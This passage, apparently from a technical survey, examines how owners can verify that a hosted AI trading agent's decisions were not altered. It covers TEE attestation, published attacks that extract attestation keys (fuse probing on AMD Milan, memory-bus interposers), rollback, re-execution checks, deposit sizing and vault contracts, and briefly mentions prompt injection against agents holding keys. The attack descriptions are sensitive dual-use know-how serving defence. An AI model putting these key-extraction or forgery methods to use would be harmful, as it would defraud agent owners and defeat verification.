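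1. The processor loads the software and computes a hash of it, called the *measurement*. Changing one byte of the software changes the measurement.
2. The software creates a key pair inside the TEE. The private key never leaves it.
3. The owner sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number that nobody has used before.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the new public key. It signs with an attestation key, for which the chip's manufacturer has issued a certificate.
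5. The owner checks the certificate and the signature, looks for her nonce and compares the measurement with the value she expects. She also checks that debugging is off, because a debugger could read the TEE's memory.
6. For every call, the software runs the model and signs the request together with the answer. The owner checks this signature with the public key from the report.

The nonce keeps the host from presenting an old report. The report must also include the public key. Otherwise, the host could run its own program, fetch a genuine report from an honest TEE elsewhere and pair that report with its own key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an attack of this type on encrypted connections that rely on attestation, and notes that tying the report to a nonce alone is a weak design.

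If the agent's developer publishes only the expected measurement, the owner can tell that the developer's program is running but not what it does. Xie and colleagues therefore want the source code to be public and the build to be reproducible, so that anyone can read the code, compile it and get the same measurement. Even then, somebody has to read the code carefully. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of an approved program that has a function for exporting secrets and still has it after attestation.

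A program often loads the model's weights from a file after it starts, so an approved program can run a tampered model. To prevent this, the measured software should contain a hash of the weights and reject any file that doesn't match.

### What the signature covers in the ETH sale

If the host changes "hold" to "sell 10 ETH" after the answer leaves the TEE, or removes a condition from the answer, the signature no longer matches. If the host swaps in a cheaper model, the check on the weights fails, and a modified program has the wrong measurement. As with a web proof, the model's random word choice does not interfere with these checks.

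Trusted hardware, like a proof of inference, does not stop the host from giving the model a false price if the host supplies the request, or from swapping the address if the host builds the transaction.

Moving more of the agent into the TEE closes both gaps. The agent's program can fetch the price itself, as a TEE relay does, and it can build and sign the transaction inside the TEE with a key the host has never had. The host can then only delay or discard what passes through it. But every added part makes the attested program longer, and a bug in any part could let the host tamper with the agent again. The agent also remains vulnerable to prompt injection.

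### Malware and hostile administrators

TEE makers design their products to withstand malware and administrators. Even an attacker with full control of the operating system should see only encrypted data in a TEE. This would stop most recorded local attacks, including the theft of signing keys from infected computers.

The protection depends on the chip's software, and researchers keep finding flaws in it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists several recent attacks on SEV-SNP that a hostile administrator can carry out. StackWarp exploits poor coordination between the parts of a processor core to redirect a protected program. Fabricked changes how the chip routes data while the machine starts up. AMD responded to these attacks with updates that have higher version numbers, so a verifier can require a report from a fixed version.

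This works only if old versions can't pose as new ones. AMD derives the attestation key from a secret seed in the chip by repeated hashing. In slightly simplified form, firmware with version number *v* receives

seedᵥ = hash applied 255 − *v* times to the root seed

Firmware version 11 can compute the seed for version 10 by hashing its own seed once more, but version 10 can't compute the seed for version 11 without reversing the hash. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore gets only old keys. The security of all these keys depends on the root seed, which the chip stores in fuses and hides soon after it starts.

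Shen and Qin stole that seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. They first exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware, which AMD had mentioned in a 2021 bulletin, to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They couldn't read the fuses, but they could still write to them. A fuse starts at 0 and can be permanently set to 1. They set one fuse to 1, restarted the machine and checked the attestation key, which changed only if the fuse had held 0. Repeating this for all 256 fuses reveals the whole seed. This destroys the seed in the chip, but the attacker has a copy and can forge a report for any firmware version.

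The attacker needs administrator control of the server and the ability to rewrite its firmware, which many servers allow through their remote management system. A company that rents out servers has both. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first flaw in January 2026 and about the fuses in April. AMD published a notice about the first flaw in May. Shen and Qin's proposed fixes include write protection in the fuse hardware and changes to the start-up code that is fixed at manufacture. A verifier's safest response is probably to refuse reports from Milan processors.

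### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Someone with physical access to the machine can attack the wires between the processor and its memory. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Affected systems | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory; on SGX, both reading and writing |
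| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; on AMD, signing keys from a protected virtual machine |

All three exploit the fact that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. Earlier SGX chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave this up when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The server version also dropped protection against someone putting old data back into memory.

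Battering RAM's interposer redirects memory accesses so that two addresses lead to the same physical location. An attacker can then reach protected data through an address that isn't protected. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says that it leaves no trace and that maintenance staff in a data centre could carry it out.

WireTap and TEE.fail only listen. To see how listening can reveal a key, consider how Intel's attestation software signs a report. It draws a one-time secret number *k* and computes

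*s* = (*z* + *r*·*d*) / *k*

where *z* is a hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *r* is a public number derived from *k*. Anyone who learns *k* can solve for *d*. With small numbers modulo 101, suppose *z* = 20, *r* = 7 and *s* = 46, and the attacker finds out that *k* = 9. Then *d* = (46·9 − 20)/7 = 394/7. Since 394 leaves 91, *d* is 13.

The software doesn't store *k* where an attacker can read it, but to calculate *r*, it splits *k* into short pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a table in memory. Equal entries look the same when encrypted, so an attacker who has recorded these encrypted forms can recognise each entry when the software uses it and recover *k* piece by piece. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature, but they also had to control the operating system so that it placed the table on the one memory module they were watching.

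Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They took the key from an Intel machine that passed every check as fully up to date.

AMD and Intel don't plan to fix this on existing chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that SEV-SNP isn't meant to protect against physical attacks and that the company will provide no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. Responding earlier to the other two attacks, Intel pointed to an integrity mode on some newer Xeons that offers additional protection against redirected addresses, as in Battering RAM, but this mode doesn't stop an attacker from observing memory traffic. Chuang and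 colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption.

That position is defensible for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts that company's physical security. It is much harder to defend for blockchain projects, many of which let anyone join with any machine that passes attestation. These projects are meant to avoid trusting the operator, who has physical access to the machine.

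### What a stolen key means for a verifier far away

A verifier examines only the report, not the chip. A host with a stolen attestation key can therefore sign a false report that contains the approved measurement and the host's own public key. It can then sign "sell 10 ETH" with the matching private key. All the checks in the steps above succeed, even though no TEE or model was involved.

The attacker also doesn't need access to the machine that runs the genuine agent. They can steal a key from any server of an accepted type, and anyone can buy one. A single stolen key puts every verifier that accepts any genuine chip at risk until the manufacturer discovers the theft and revokes the key.

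Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with Dstack, the blockchain company Phala's toolkit for running programs in TDX. They ran a language model's web interface without TEE protection. It still passed Nvidia's attestation because they presented a report from a graphics processor in another computer as their own. They also attacked BuilderNet, a system that uses TDX to assemble Ethereum blocks, and showed that a malicious operator could trade ahead of its users without detection.

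Phala responded to WireTap by moving away from SGX and said its own network was unaffected because only approved machines could hold its master key. Switching from SGX to TDX wouldn't be enough, since TEE.fail breaks both. Restricting which machines may take part is the more useful measure.

Intel's attestation key passes through main memory, where an interposer can observe it in use. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a program on AMD hardware, but not the attestation key, because AMD's security processor signs the reports. The same attack could also expose an agent's wallet key if the agent keeps it in the same kind of virtual machine. On AMD's Milan processors, however, an administrator can get the attestation key without an interposer.

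### Checking where the chip is

If physical access makes the difference, a verifier should find out who has it. Ordinary attestation doesn't show this, so Sakurai adds a second certificate. Each processor has a unique ID, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. An organisation such as a cloud provider signs the IDs of the processors in its own guarded buildings. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then looks for the same ID in the organisation's certificate.

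A key that an attacker extracts from their own server fails this check because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's ID, which the organisation never signed. The extra check took 5.2 milliseconds on a TDX machine and 5.5 milliseconds on an SGX machine.

As an alternative, AMD lets registered cloud providers, but apparently no one else, use an attestation key that identifies them. Intel has a system similar to Sakurai's for its own processors. Another design uses a separate security chip to attest to the location, which takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, and its members vote on additions after checks that can include inspecting the machine in person.

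All of these move trust to the organisation that runs the building. A dishonest technician there can still install an interposer. With the software attack on Milan, an administrator could also steal an approved machine's key without opening the case. Forged reports would then carry an ID that the organisation had signed, so the organisation would have to revoke the certificates for those machines. Sakurai's system allows it to do this without waiting for the manufacturer.

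### Restoring an old state or running two copies

Even an uncompromised TEE loses all its data when it restarts. An agent with a memory has to save it on the host's disk, encrypted so that only the same software in the TEE can decrypt it. The host can't read or edit the saved copy, but it can keep old copies.

Suppose the owner lets her agent sell at most 10 ETH a day. The agent sells 10 ETH and saves a note that it has reached the limit. The host then carries out a *rollback* by stopping the TEE, replacing the agent's saved data with a copy from an hour earlier, and restarting the TEE. The old copy opens correctly but contains no record of the sale, so the agent may sell another 10 ETH.

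In *forking*, the host starts two copies from the same saved state. It lets one copy download a gloomy news article, blocks it for the other, and then uses whichever decision it prefers. Attestation detects neither attack, because every copy runs the approved software.

A counter that can only go up exposes a rollback. The agent raises the counter before each action and saves the new value with its memory. If the counter is at 42 and a restored copy of the memory contains 41, the software stops. The counter also exposes forked copies, because when one copy raises it, the value saved by the others no longer matches. The counter has to be somewhere the host can't reset it, such as on a separate chip or a group of other machines. A power cut after the counter goes up but before the new value is saved can lock out an agent whose memory is intact.

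For an agent that manages money on a blockchain, the vault contract can store the number of the last order it accepted, and the TEE can put the next number in each order it signs. After a rollback, the TEE would sign a second order numbered 42, which the contract would reject. Two forked copies of the agent could both sign an order numbered 43, but the contract would accept only the first to arrive.

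The host can still choose which of the two arrives first. To expose this, the contract could require the TEE to record a hash of each request on the blockchain before the model answers, and accept only one request for each number. That adds a fee and a delay to every decision.

Keeping no state avoids the problem altogether, but an agent that learns from its past trades can't do that. A relay can.

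### Sealed relays for model calls

AEGIS (Xie et al., June 2026) puts a router's handling of requests and answers into a TEE so that the router's operator can't rewrite them. The operator's ordinary computer still chooses which account to use and handles billing, but the text of the conversation passes only through the TEE.

A small program on the client's machine first checks the attestation report. It sends the request only if the report contains the expected measurement, the program's own nonce and the certificate of the current connection. The software in the TEE then forwards the request to the provider and returns the answer, both unchanged. The operator selects the provider by name, but the address for each name is part of the measured software, so the operator can't redirect requests to its own server. If somebody cuts an answer short, the client can tell because the end marker is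 missing.

Xie and colleagues reproduced four attacks on an ordinary router, including rewritten tool calls and attacks that begin only after a trigger. All four succeeded there and failed against AEGIS. They also bound the chance that the operator learns anything about a request beyond details such as its length and timing:

advantage ≤ *ε*(isolation) + *ε*(execution) + *ε*(attestation) + *ε*(client connection) + *ε*(provider connection)

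Each *ε* is the attacker's advantage against one component, and all five are negligible if the components are sound. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks. If an attacker has stolen an attestation key, the third term is no longer small and the bound provides no guarantee.

The measured delay is short. For a small request, AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds, of which 3.7 would also occur if the same relay ran without a TEE. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds. The delay grows with the size of the request, to 52 milliseconds for 1 MB and 183 for 4 MB, because the TEE encrypts and copies every byte. Calls to real models took about a second, so few users would notice the added delay. The delay figures cover only the relay, since the model runs outside the TEE at its provider.

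The trusted part is 851 lines of code, short enough to review carefully. To test this, the researchers planted ten errors in it. OpenAI's Codex found eight, and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. These results are encouraging, but someone with malicious intent may hide a flaw better than the researchers did.

AEGIS relies on an honest client, so it is less useful to an investor who distrusts the agent's developer. It protects the live connection but leaves no signed receipt for a vault contract to check. Xie and colleagues note that receipts could be added, and the signed answers described earlier would serve the same purpose.

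### Machines that the customer owns

Companies increasingly run models on their own premises, where the model's supplier does not control the hardware. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) recommends two checks before such a machine receives weights, passwords or private data. Attestation should show that the running software is approved. *Provenance*, a signed history of how a file was produced, should show that the model and other files the machine loads are approved too.

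Tying an agent's signing key to attestation can prevent tampering as well as detect it. If only the approved software can get the key, a host that modifies the software can't sign anything. The Agentic AI Foundation tested this rule with a small program that released a key for the approved software measurement and refused it for a changed one. The test used invented attestation data and a placeholder key, so it confirms the logic but not the security of any hardware.

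A machine can change after it passes the check, so Microsoft makes access expire unless the machine supplies fresh evidence. It also recommends a separate program that uses fixed rules to decide which of the model's proposed actions may go ahead. Microsoft relies on physical controls for attacks that measurement can't detect, but here the customer controls access to the building.

Companies that run many agents also need evidence in a common format. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that in August the Linux Foundation took over the governance of TRACE, an open format for such evidence. The security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. A TRACE record links the hardware and software that ran to the policies, types of data and tools the agent used. OPAQUE's chief executive said that TRACE can prove what agents "actually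 did". That proof is only as reliable as the hardware, because a forged attestation would make a false record convincing.

### Ordinary laptops and phones

Most owners of a personal agent don't have suitable hardware. Intel has discontinued the consumer version of SGX, which resisted the memory-bus attacks better than its successors. TDX and SEV-SNP are built for servers. Arm has designed an equivalent called CCA, but Sakurai could test it only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

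Many phones have Arm's TrustZone, which separates a secure area from the normal system. Manufacturers usually decide what runs in that area, so an owner can't simply install an agent there. Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *DisARMed*, broke into TrustZone with a memory attack that made two addresses lead to the same memory. They started from an ordinary program with no special rights over the operating system. Like smartcards, the security chips in laptops protect the signing key but not the decision.

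An owner who wants an attested agent will therefore usually have to rent a server with a TEE. A large data centre is also better for people who rely on somebody else's agent, because the agent's developer can't take apart a machine there.

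## Can running the model again catch tampering?

An owner who can't get an attested server can check a decision by running the model again on another machine. Vigna's scheme for mobile agents already relied on this method, called *re-execution*. If the host reports "sell 10 ETH" but the second machine answers "hold" to the same request, the host may have altered the answer. The checker needs the model's weights, so the method suits open models. Only the provider can rerun a closed model such as Claude.

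### Committees, challenges and spot checks

In a *committee*, several machines run the model on every request and vote on the answer. If one host changes its answer, the other members can outvote it before anybody acts on the result. However, *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of these repeated runs at two to three times that of a single run.

A *challenge* system takes less computation because one host runs the model, and its result stands unless somebody disputes it during the *challenge period*. The host first pays a deposit into a contract. Anyone can rerun the model and dispute the result, and a host that loses the dispute forfeits its deposit. Developers call such systems "optimistic" because they treat each result as correct until somebody challenges it.

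In *spot checks*, a checker reruns the model for a random sample of the results. The host doesn't know which results the checker will pick, so it risks its deposit every time it cheats.

Some networks check whether machines give similar answers instead of repeating each request. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for Gaia, a network of privately run models. Checkers send test questions to all machines that should be running the same model and flag those whose answers differ in meaning from the rest. They combine their findings every 12 hours. In a test with three models and 20 factual questions, the differences between models were tens of times larger than the variation within one model. This approach should expose a host that always runs the wrong model, but it would miss one that answers the test questions honestly and alters a single sell order.

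### How a dispute narrows to one step

A blockchain contract can't run a language model to settle a dispute, but it can run one small step of the calculation. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, treat the calculation as a chain of states, S₀ to Sₙ, in which one instruction leads from each state to the next. A hash tree reduces each state to a short commitment. Suppose there are eight steps. The host and the challenger agree on S₀, which contains the model and the input, but disagree on the result, S₈:

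1. The challenger states S₄, and the host agrees. The error must be in steps 5 to 8.
2. The challenger states S₆, and the host disagrees. The error must be in step 5 or 6.
3. The challenger states S₅, and the host agrees, which leaves step 6.
4. The contract starts from S₅, carries out step 6 and checks whose version of S₆ is right.

The host can also lie about a midpoint, but that only moves the dispute to a different step. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so a dispute over a trillion instructions takes about 40 rounds. A party that misses a deadline loses the dispute.

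Because the contract settles disputes, one honest checker is enough. If each of ten checkers has a 50% chance of being dishonest, at least one is honest 99.9% of the time, but a majority are honest only 38% of the time. Both figures assume that the checkers act independently. An honest checker must also be online and able to reach the contract.

The contract's instructions are for a simple simulated processor with at most 4 GB of memory, but the model that Conway and colleagues used takes up 26 GB. They therefore split the search into two stages. The parties first look for the disputed operation, such as one matrix product, and can use graphics processors for this. They then look for the disputed instruction inside that operation.

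TAO narrows a dispute only as far as a single operation. For one pass of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this takes 13 rounds, and the challenger does between 46% and 100% of the work of a normal pass. If the answer has many tokens, the parties must first find the earliest disputed token.

### Why honest machines disagree

The contract can settle a dispute this way only if each step has exactly one correct result. But graphics processors differ in the order in which they add numbers, so floating-point rounding can give different results for the same step. In an example from *Hawkeye* (2026), the same operation gives 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100.

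Results can also change on a single machine with the batch size, the number of requests it processes together, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. According to *Vosti* (2026), they can also change when the software splits a long prompt into pieces, or discards stored results and computes them again. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 16 of 20 repeated runs on the same input matched the first run token for token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the same request 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always picked the highest-scoring token.

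A tiny numerical difference changes a token only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. But each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can make the rest of the answer diverge, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out. An agent that writes a page of reasoning before it decides is therefore harder to check by rerunning the model than one that answers "sell" or "hold" straight away.

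Random word choice is easier to deal with, because the random numbers behind it come from a starting value called a *seed*. A checker with the same seed gets the same numbers.

### Making inference exactly repeatable

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that tries to remove all these differences. Each request fixes the type of graphics processor, the driver, the software version and the seed. Custom routines add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. If neither run was tampered with, a rerun should then produce exactly the same bytes, so a checker only needs to compare two hashes.

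The host signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes it with encrypted copies of both. During the challenge period, anyone can ask a few randomly chosen machines for a "light audit", which carries no penalty, or file a full challenge. In a full challenge, a committee reruns the request inside TEEs, which hide the decrypted text from the members' operators. The host loses its deposit unless at least two thirds of the committee confirm its answer.

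Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two machines with H100 processors, and all 10,000 runs matched. The special routines made inference about 1.8% slower. But no runs matched between an A100 and an H100. The hash covered the tokens' scores as well as the tokens, and the scores differed by only about 10⁻⁷, so the two processors may still have produced the same words.

An exact comparison can flag an honest host whose hardware is faulty. During testing, defective memory caused mismatches, and EigenAI now requires error-correcting memory. The voting rule can also reject an honest host's correct answer. Alves and colleagues assume that at least two thirds of the possible committee members are honest. If exactly two thirds are honest and the rest always vote against a correct answer, a random committee of 30 will reject it about 42% of the time. EigenAI therefore needs the share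 of honest members to be clearly above the stated minimum.

The checker may not need the same processor. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that ordinary inference software almost always produces exactly the same results when rerun if the checker knows the hardware, the software versions and the batch size. The exceptions were a few routines in which parallel calculations add to the same number in whatever order they finish. The batch size is the only setting that changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per pass.

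Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the results of four Nvidia processors, including the A100 and H100, bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Most of the tests covered single blocks of a model with 4 billion parameters, and one covered a full pass. Ordinary processors are slow at this work, so the program seems better suited to settling disputes than to routine checks.

### Accepting a measured difference

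*TopLoc* presents a method of the same name that tolerates small differences. It uses the *activations* of the model's last layer, the numbers the model computes just before it scores the next token. Changes in rounding affect large activations less than small ones, so the host records the 128 largest once every 32 tokens and stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial. The record takes 258 bytes, while the full set of activations would take 262 KB.

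The checker gives the model the prompt and the finished answer together. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the model processes all the tokens at once. It also prevents one changed token from invalidating the comparison. The checker then compares the large activations with the host's record. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. With 16-bit numbers, the check fails if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 or a median of more than 8.

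In the experiments, honest runs stayed well inside these limits, even when the host and the checker used different processors or software. At most 28 exponents differed, and the average mantissa difference never exceeded 6.3. TopLoc accepted every honest run and rejected every run that used a different model, lower precision than claimed, or a secretly altered prompt, such as one telling the model to praise tacos. It can therefore detect tampering that happens before inference if the checker has the original prompt. The margin was much smaller for 8-bit numbers. A malicious customer might also search for prompts on which honest hosts fail the check.

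### What an attacker can do inside the tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues point out a serious gap in methods like TopLoc. If the model answers "hold", the host can write "sell 10 ETH" itself, run the model over the prompt and this false answer, and record the resulting activations. When the checker repeats the run, the activations match. The check shows that the stated model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. TopLoc's perfect detection rates therefore don't measure how well it catches the simplest form of tampering after inference.

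Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, also checks the choice of tokens. To choose randomly, most inference programs add a random number to each token's score and take the highest total. A checker with the same seed can recompute these totals. If "hold" totals 6.3 and "sell" totals 5.4, a host that reports "sell" has to explain a gap of 0.9, while an honest host usually has a gap of zero. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) notes that without a shared seed, a provider can claim to have drawn any token that had some chance of appearing.

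In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched when the model was run again. A checker that rejected any answer with a mismatch would still reject about 87% of honest 100-token answers, if exactly 98% of tokens matched and mismatches were independent. Their method instead averages the gaps between the two runs over many tokens. It recognised a model compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens but needed thousands to detect some smaller changes, so a short decision gives little evidence about which model produced it. To catch a swapped word, the checker should look at the largest gap in the answer, since an average could hide it.

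Yao and colleagues tested what an attacker can achieve within a tolerance. For each operation in a model, they measured how far honest results differed across four types of graphics processor, and set a limit at three times the largest difference. They compared these measured limits with mathematical limits on rounding error. They then simulated an attacker changing the results of many operations, within the limits, to push the model towards a chosen token.

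| Limits used for Qwen3-8B | Highest success rate of the attack in any group of targets |
|---|---|
| Measured on real processors | 0% |
| Mathematical, assuming rounding errors partly cancel | 2.4% |
| Mathematical, worst case | 12.6% |

The measured limits also caused no false accusations in 1,000 honest runs. But applying them requires a vote by a committee with an honest majority, so a single honest challenger is no longer enough.

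The 0% is also less reassuring for an agent choosing between two close options. Even in the easiest group, the attacker's target was on average about 18 points behind the model's first choice, and the attack closed less than one point of that gap. If "sell" were only half a point behind "hold", the same attack would probably work. Yao and colleagues suggest breaking near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This would stop the host from choosing between tied tokens, but the host might still push a score across the threshold that defines a tie.

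### How large the deposit must be

A deposit deters a rational host only if cheating loses money on average. Let *G* be the gain from a cheat, *p* the chance of a check and *S* the deposit. If the host gains only when nobody checks, cheating doesn't pay when

(1 − *p*)·*G* < *p*·*S*, or *S* > *G*·(1 − *p*)/*p*

If tampering would gain the host $1,000,000 and 5% of results are checked, a host that tampers can expect to gain $950,000 and lose 5% of its deposit. The deposit must therefore exceed $19,000,000 for tampering to lose money on average.

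This formula applies when the check can still stop the payment. If the host keeps the stolen money, *G*, even after detection, the condition becomes *S* > *G*/*p*, and the deposit must exceed $20,000,000. Alves and colleagues use the first condition in their text but the second in their payoff diagram.

| Share of results checked | Deposit if detection stops the $1,000,000 gain | Deposit if the thief keeps the $1,000,000 |
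|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000,000 | $100,000,000 |
| 5% | $19,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 100% | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The two columns always differ by the amount stolen, which matters most when checks are frequent. A vault that waits for a check on every transfer needs no deposit from the host, but if it pays first, the deposit must exceed the possible theft even when the checker catches every fraud. To protect a single $19,000 sale of ETH with a 5% chance of a check after payment, the host would have to lock up more than $380,000. The owner may not receive any of it, because EigenAI divides a forfeited deposit between challengers and verifiers, and may burn the rest or return it to a common treasury.

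Real systems may need a larger deposit. If the checks miss one fraud in five, a 5% checking rate catches only 4% of frauds, and the required deposit rises from $20,000,000 to $25,000,000. A host can also steal from many agents at once and lose its deposit only once. If it makes twenty simultaneous thefts of $1,000,000, a 5% rate has a 64% chance of checking at least one of them, so the deposit would have to exceed about $31,000,000.

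TAO's calculation compares the penalty with the computing cost a host saves by running a cheaper model. It treats targeted attacks as unprofitable because they cost far more than the fee for the task. But it leaves out what the host could earn from the altered decision, which could be millions if the agent manages a large fund.

Somebody also has to do the checking. Conway and colleagues describe the "verifier's dilemma", in which checkers earn nothing when hosts rarely cheat, so they stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again. Their remedy is to make each checker prove now and then that it knows the result. A hash of the checker's address and the result determines whether that checker must respond, so it has to know the result to find out. Checkers that fail to respond when required pay a penalty. But checkers could share one machine's result instead of running the model themselves.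 The remedy also requires every run to give exactly the same result, because even a tiny difference would change the hash.

### Waiting for the challenge period

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical challenge period at seven days. An owner who wants to sell when ETH drops below $2,000 can't wait a week, because the price may have changed a lot by then. If the vault pays at once, the owner can rely only on the deposit. Dishonest challengers can also delay a correct result by starting disputes they are bound to lose.

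Chan and colleagues try to shorten the wait by running the model in a TEE. The user gets an attested answer after about half a second and can treat it as provisionally final. A random draw selects some answers for a zero-knowledge proof, and anyone can still challenge the others during the usual period. If an attacker has stolen an attestation key, a challenger can rerun the model and expose the forged answer.

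For large transfers, this saves little time. Chan and colleagues say that high-value results become final only after a proof or the end of the challenge period, and they suggest a proof for every automated $1,000 trade. They say a proof takes more than 20 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Sable is far faster, but only for an integer version of a model.

The performance figures come from simulations. Chan and colleagues report an average delay of 0.8 seconds when 1% of answers need a proof, but their own formula gives more than 12 seconds if each proof takes 1,200 seconds. The spot checks are also rarer than they appear, because the published algorithm checks only one answer in each selected batch. If batches contain 100 answers and 1% of batches are selected, a given answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked. If spot checks were the only deterrent, deterring an irreversible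 theft of $1,000,000 would require a deposit of $10 billion.

A small committee that reruns the model before the vault pays seems a better choice for occasional large trades. It adds perhaps seconds of delay instead of days, and running an open model five times costs little compared with a $19,000 sale. But the owner has to trust most of the members.

### What the host must provide

A checker can rerun a decision only if it has the complete request, the answer, the exact model and the seed. For an exact comparison, it also needs the software versions, the hardware type and sometimes the batch size. If the host can withhold any of this without penalty, it can avoid every check, so the contract should treat missing data as a failed check.

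The request must also contain the true input. If the host changed the price to $1,900 before the first run, every honest checker will rerun the model with that price and confirm the order to sell. Checkers therefore need separate evidence of the price, such as a web proof. EigenAI's receipts don't yet cover calls to outside tools, although Alves and colleagues plan to add signed records of those calls. The client, not the host, should choose the seed, as in Sable.

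The host must commit to the request, the answer and all the settings before anyone announces which results to check. Otherwise it could cheat freely and prepare an honest record only for the results the checker picks. The random draw that selects those results must also be unpredictable until the host has committed.

*Seal, Then Sample* applies the same order within a single run. In a test with Llama-2-70B, the prover committed to the run in 163 parts and then proved five of them. If the five are chosen uniformly at random, a host that falsifies one part has a 97% chance of escaping detection. To deter an irreversible theft of $1,000,000 at those odds, the deposit would have to exceed $32,600,000.

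## How is a checked decision tied to the transaction that moves the money?

A host that holds the key to the agent's account can ignore the verified decision and sign a transfer to itself, without forging a proof. Algithami calls a blockchain key a bearer asset because whoever has it controls the money and, unlike a web service password, it can't be revoked. With the key on the host, verification produces at most an audit trail, such as VeriTrade's traces.

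Giving an agent a private key is risky even when the host is honest. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) point out in *TessPay* that a single prompt injection can cause a catastrophic loss if the agent has direct access to the key. Their design locks a payment in a contract and releases it only after checking evidence such as a web proof or an attestation.

*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, considers splitting the wallet's key among several parties. Each party would then have to run its own copy of the agent to check a decision before helping to sign the transaction. One reply suggests replacing the key with a vault contract that carries out a transaction only after verifying a proof of the agent's decision.

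Such a vault must not release funds by any route that skips the proof check. Many contracts let an administrator replace their code or withdraw the funds in an emergency. If the administrator's key is on the agent's host, an attacker who controls the host can use it to take the funds without a valid proof.

### A vault that checks the decision

Suppose the vault holds the owner's ETH and the model must answer in a fixed format, either "hold" or "sell 10 ETH, proceeds to" followed by her address. When she creates the vault, she fixes the commitment to the model, her instructions, and an identifier for the blockchain network and this particular vault. The vault could then work like this:

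```
open():                          (at most once an hour)
    number = number + 1
    price  = the oracle's current price
    expiry = now + 10 minutes

release(m, output, proof):
    require m.model   == MODEL
    require m.input   == hash(INSTRUCTIONS, price)
    require m.number  == number, and number is unused
    require m.expiry  == expiry, and now < expiry
    require m.network == NETWORK
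    require VERIFIER accepts proof for (m, output)
    (amount, asset, recipient) = parse(output)
    require output is a valid sell order
    mark number as used
    sell amount of asset and pay the proceeds to recipient
```

If any requirement fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction. The proof covers every field of *m*, so nobody can edit a field afterwards. The model's random choices come from a hash of *m*, so each request has only one valid answer.

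Removing any one of these checks lets a form of tampering back in:

| Check removed | What the host can do |
|---|---|
| Model | Run a model that always answers "sell" with the host's address, and prove that answer correctly |
| Input | Tell the model that ETH costs $1,900 when it costs $2,400, or add a sentence to the instructions |
| Sequence number | Submit the same order repeatedly until it expires, selling another 10 ETH each time |
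| Expiry time | Hold back an order made at $1,900 and submit it at $1,500, when the owner gets $4,000 less |
| Network identifier | Take a "sell" from a copy of the vault on another network, if both have the same number, price and expiry, and use it here |
| Proof | Invent any answer |
| Amount, asset and recipient taken from the output | Attach its own address or a larger amount to a genuine order to sell |

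Anyone can submit the proof, because the sale is the same no matter who submits it. The vault's parser has to be strict, though. If it only searched for the words "sell 10 ETH", it would also act on "do not sell 10 ETH".

*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a proposed standard for Ethereum contracts, requires similar checks for a different kind of proof. The proof shows that an agent's action complies with a secret set of rules, such as a company's fraud rules. The contract must compute a hash of the action it is about to carry out and compare it with the hash in the proof. It may not accept the action's hash from the caller, because a dishonest caller could submit the hash of an approved payment along with a different payment.

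### ERC-7992

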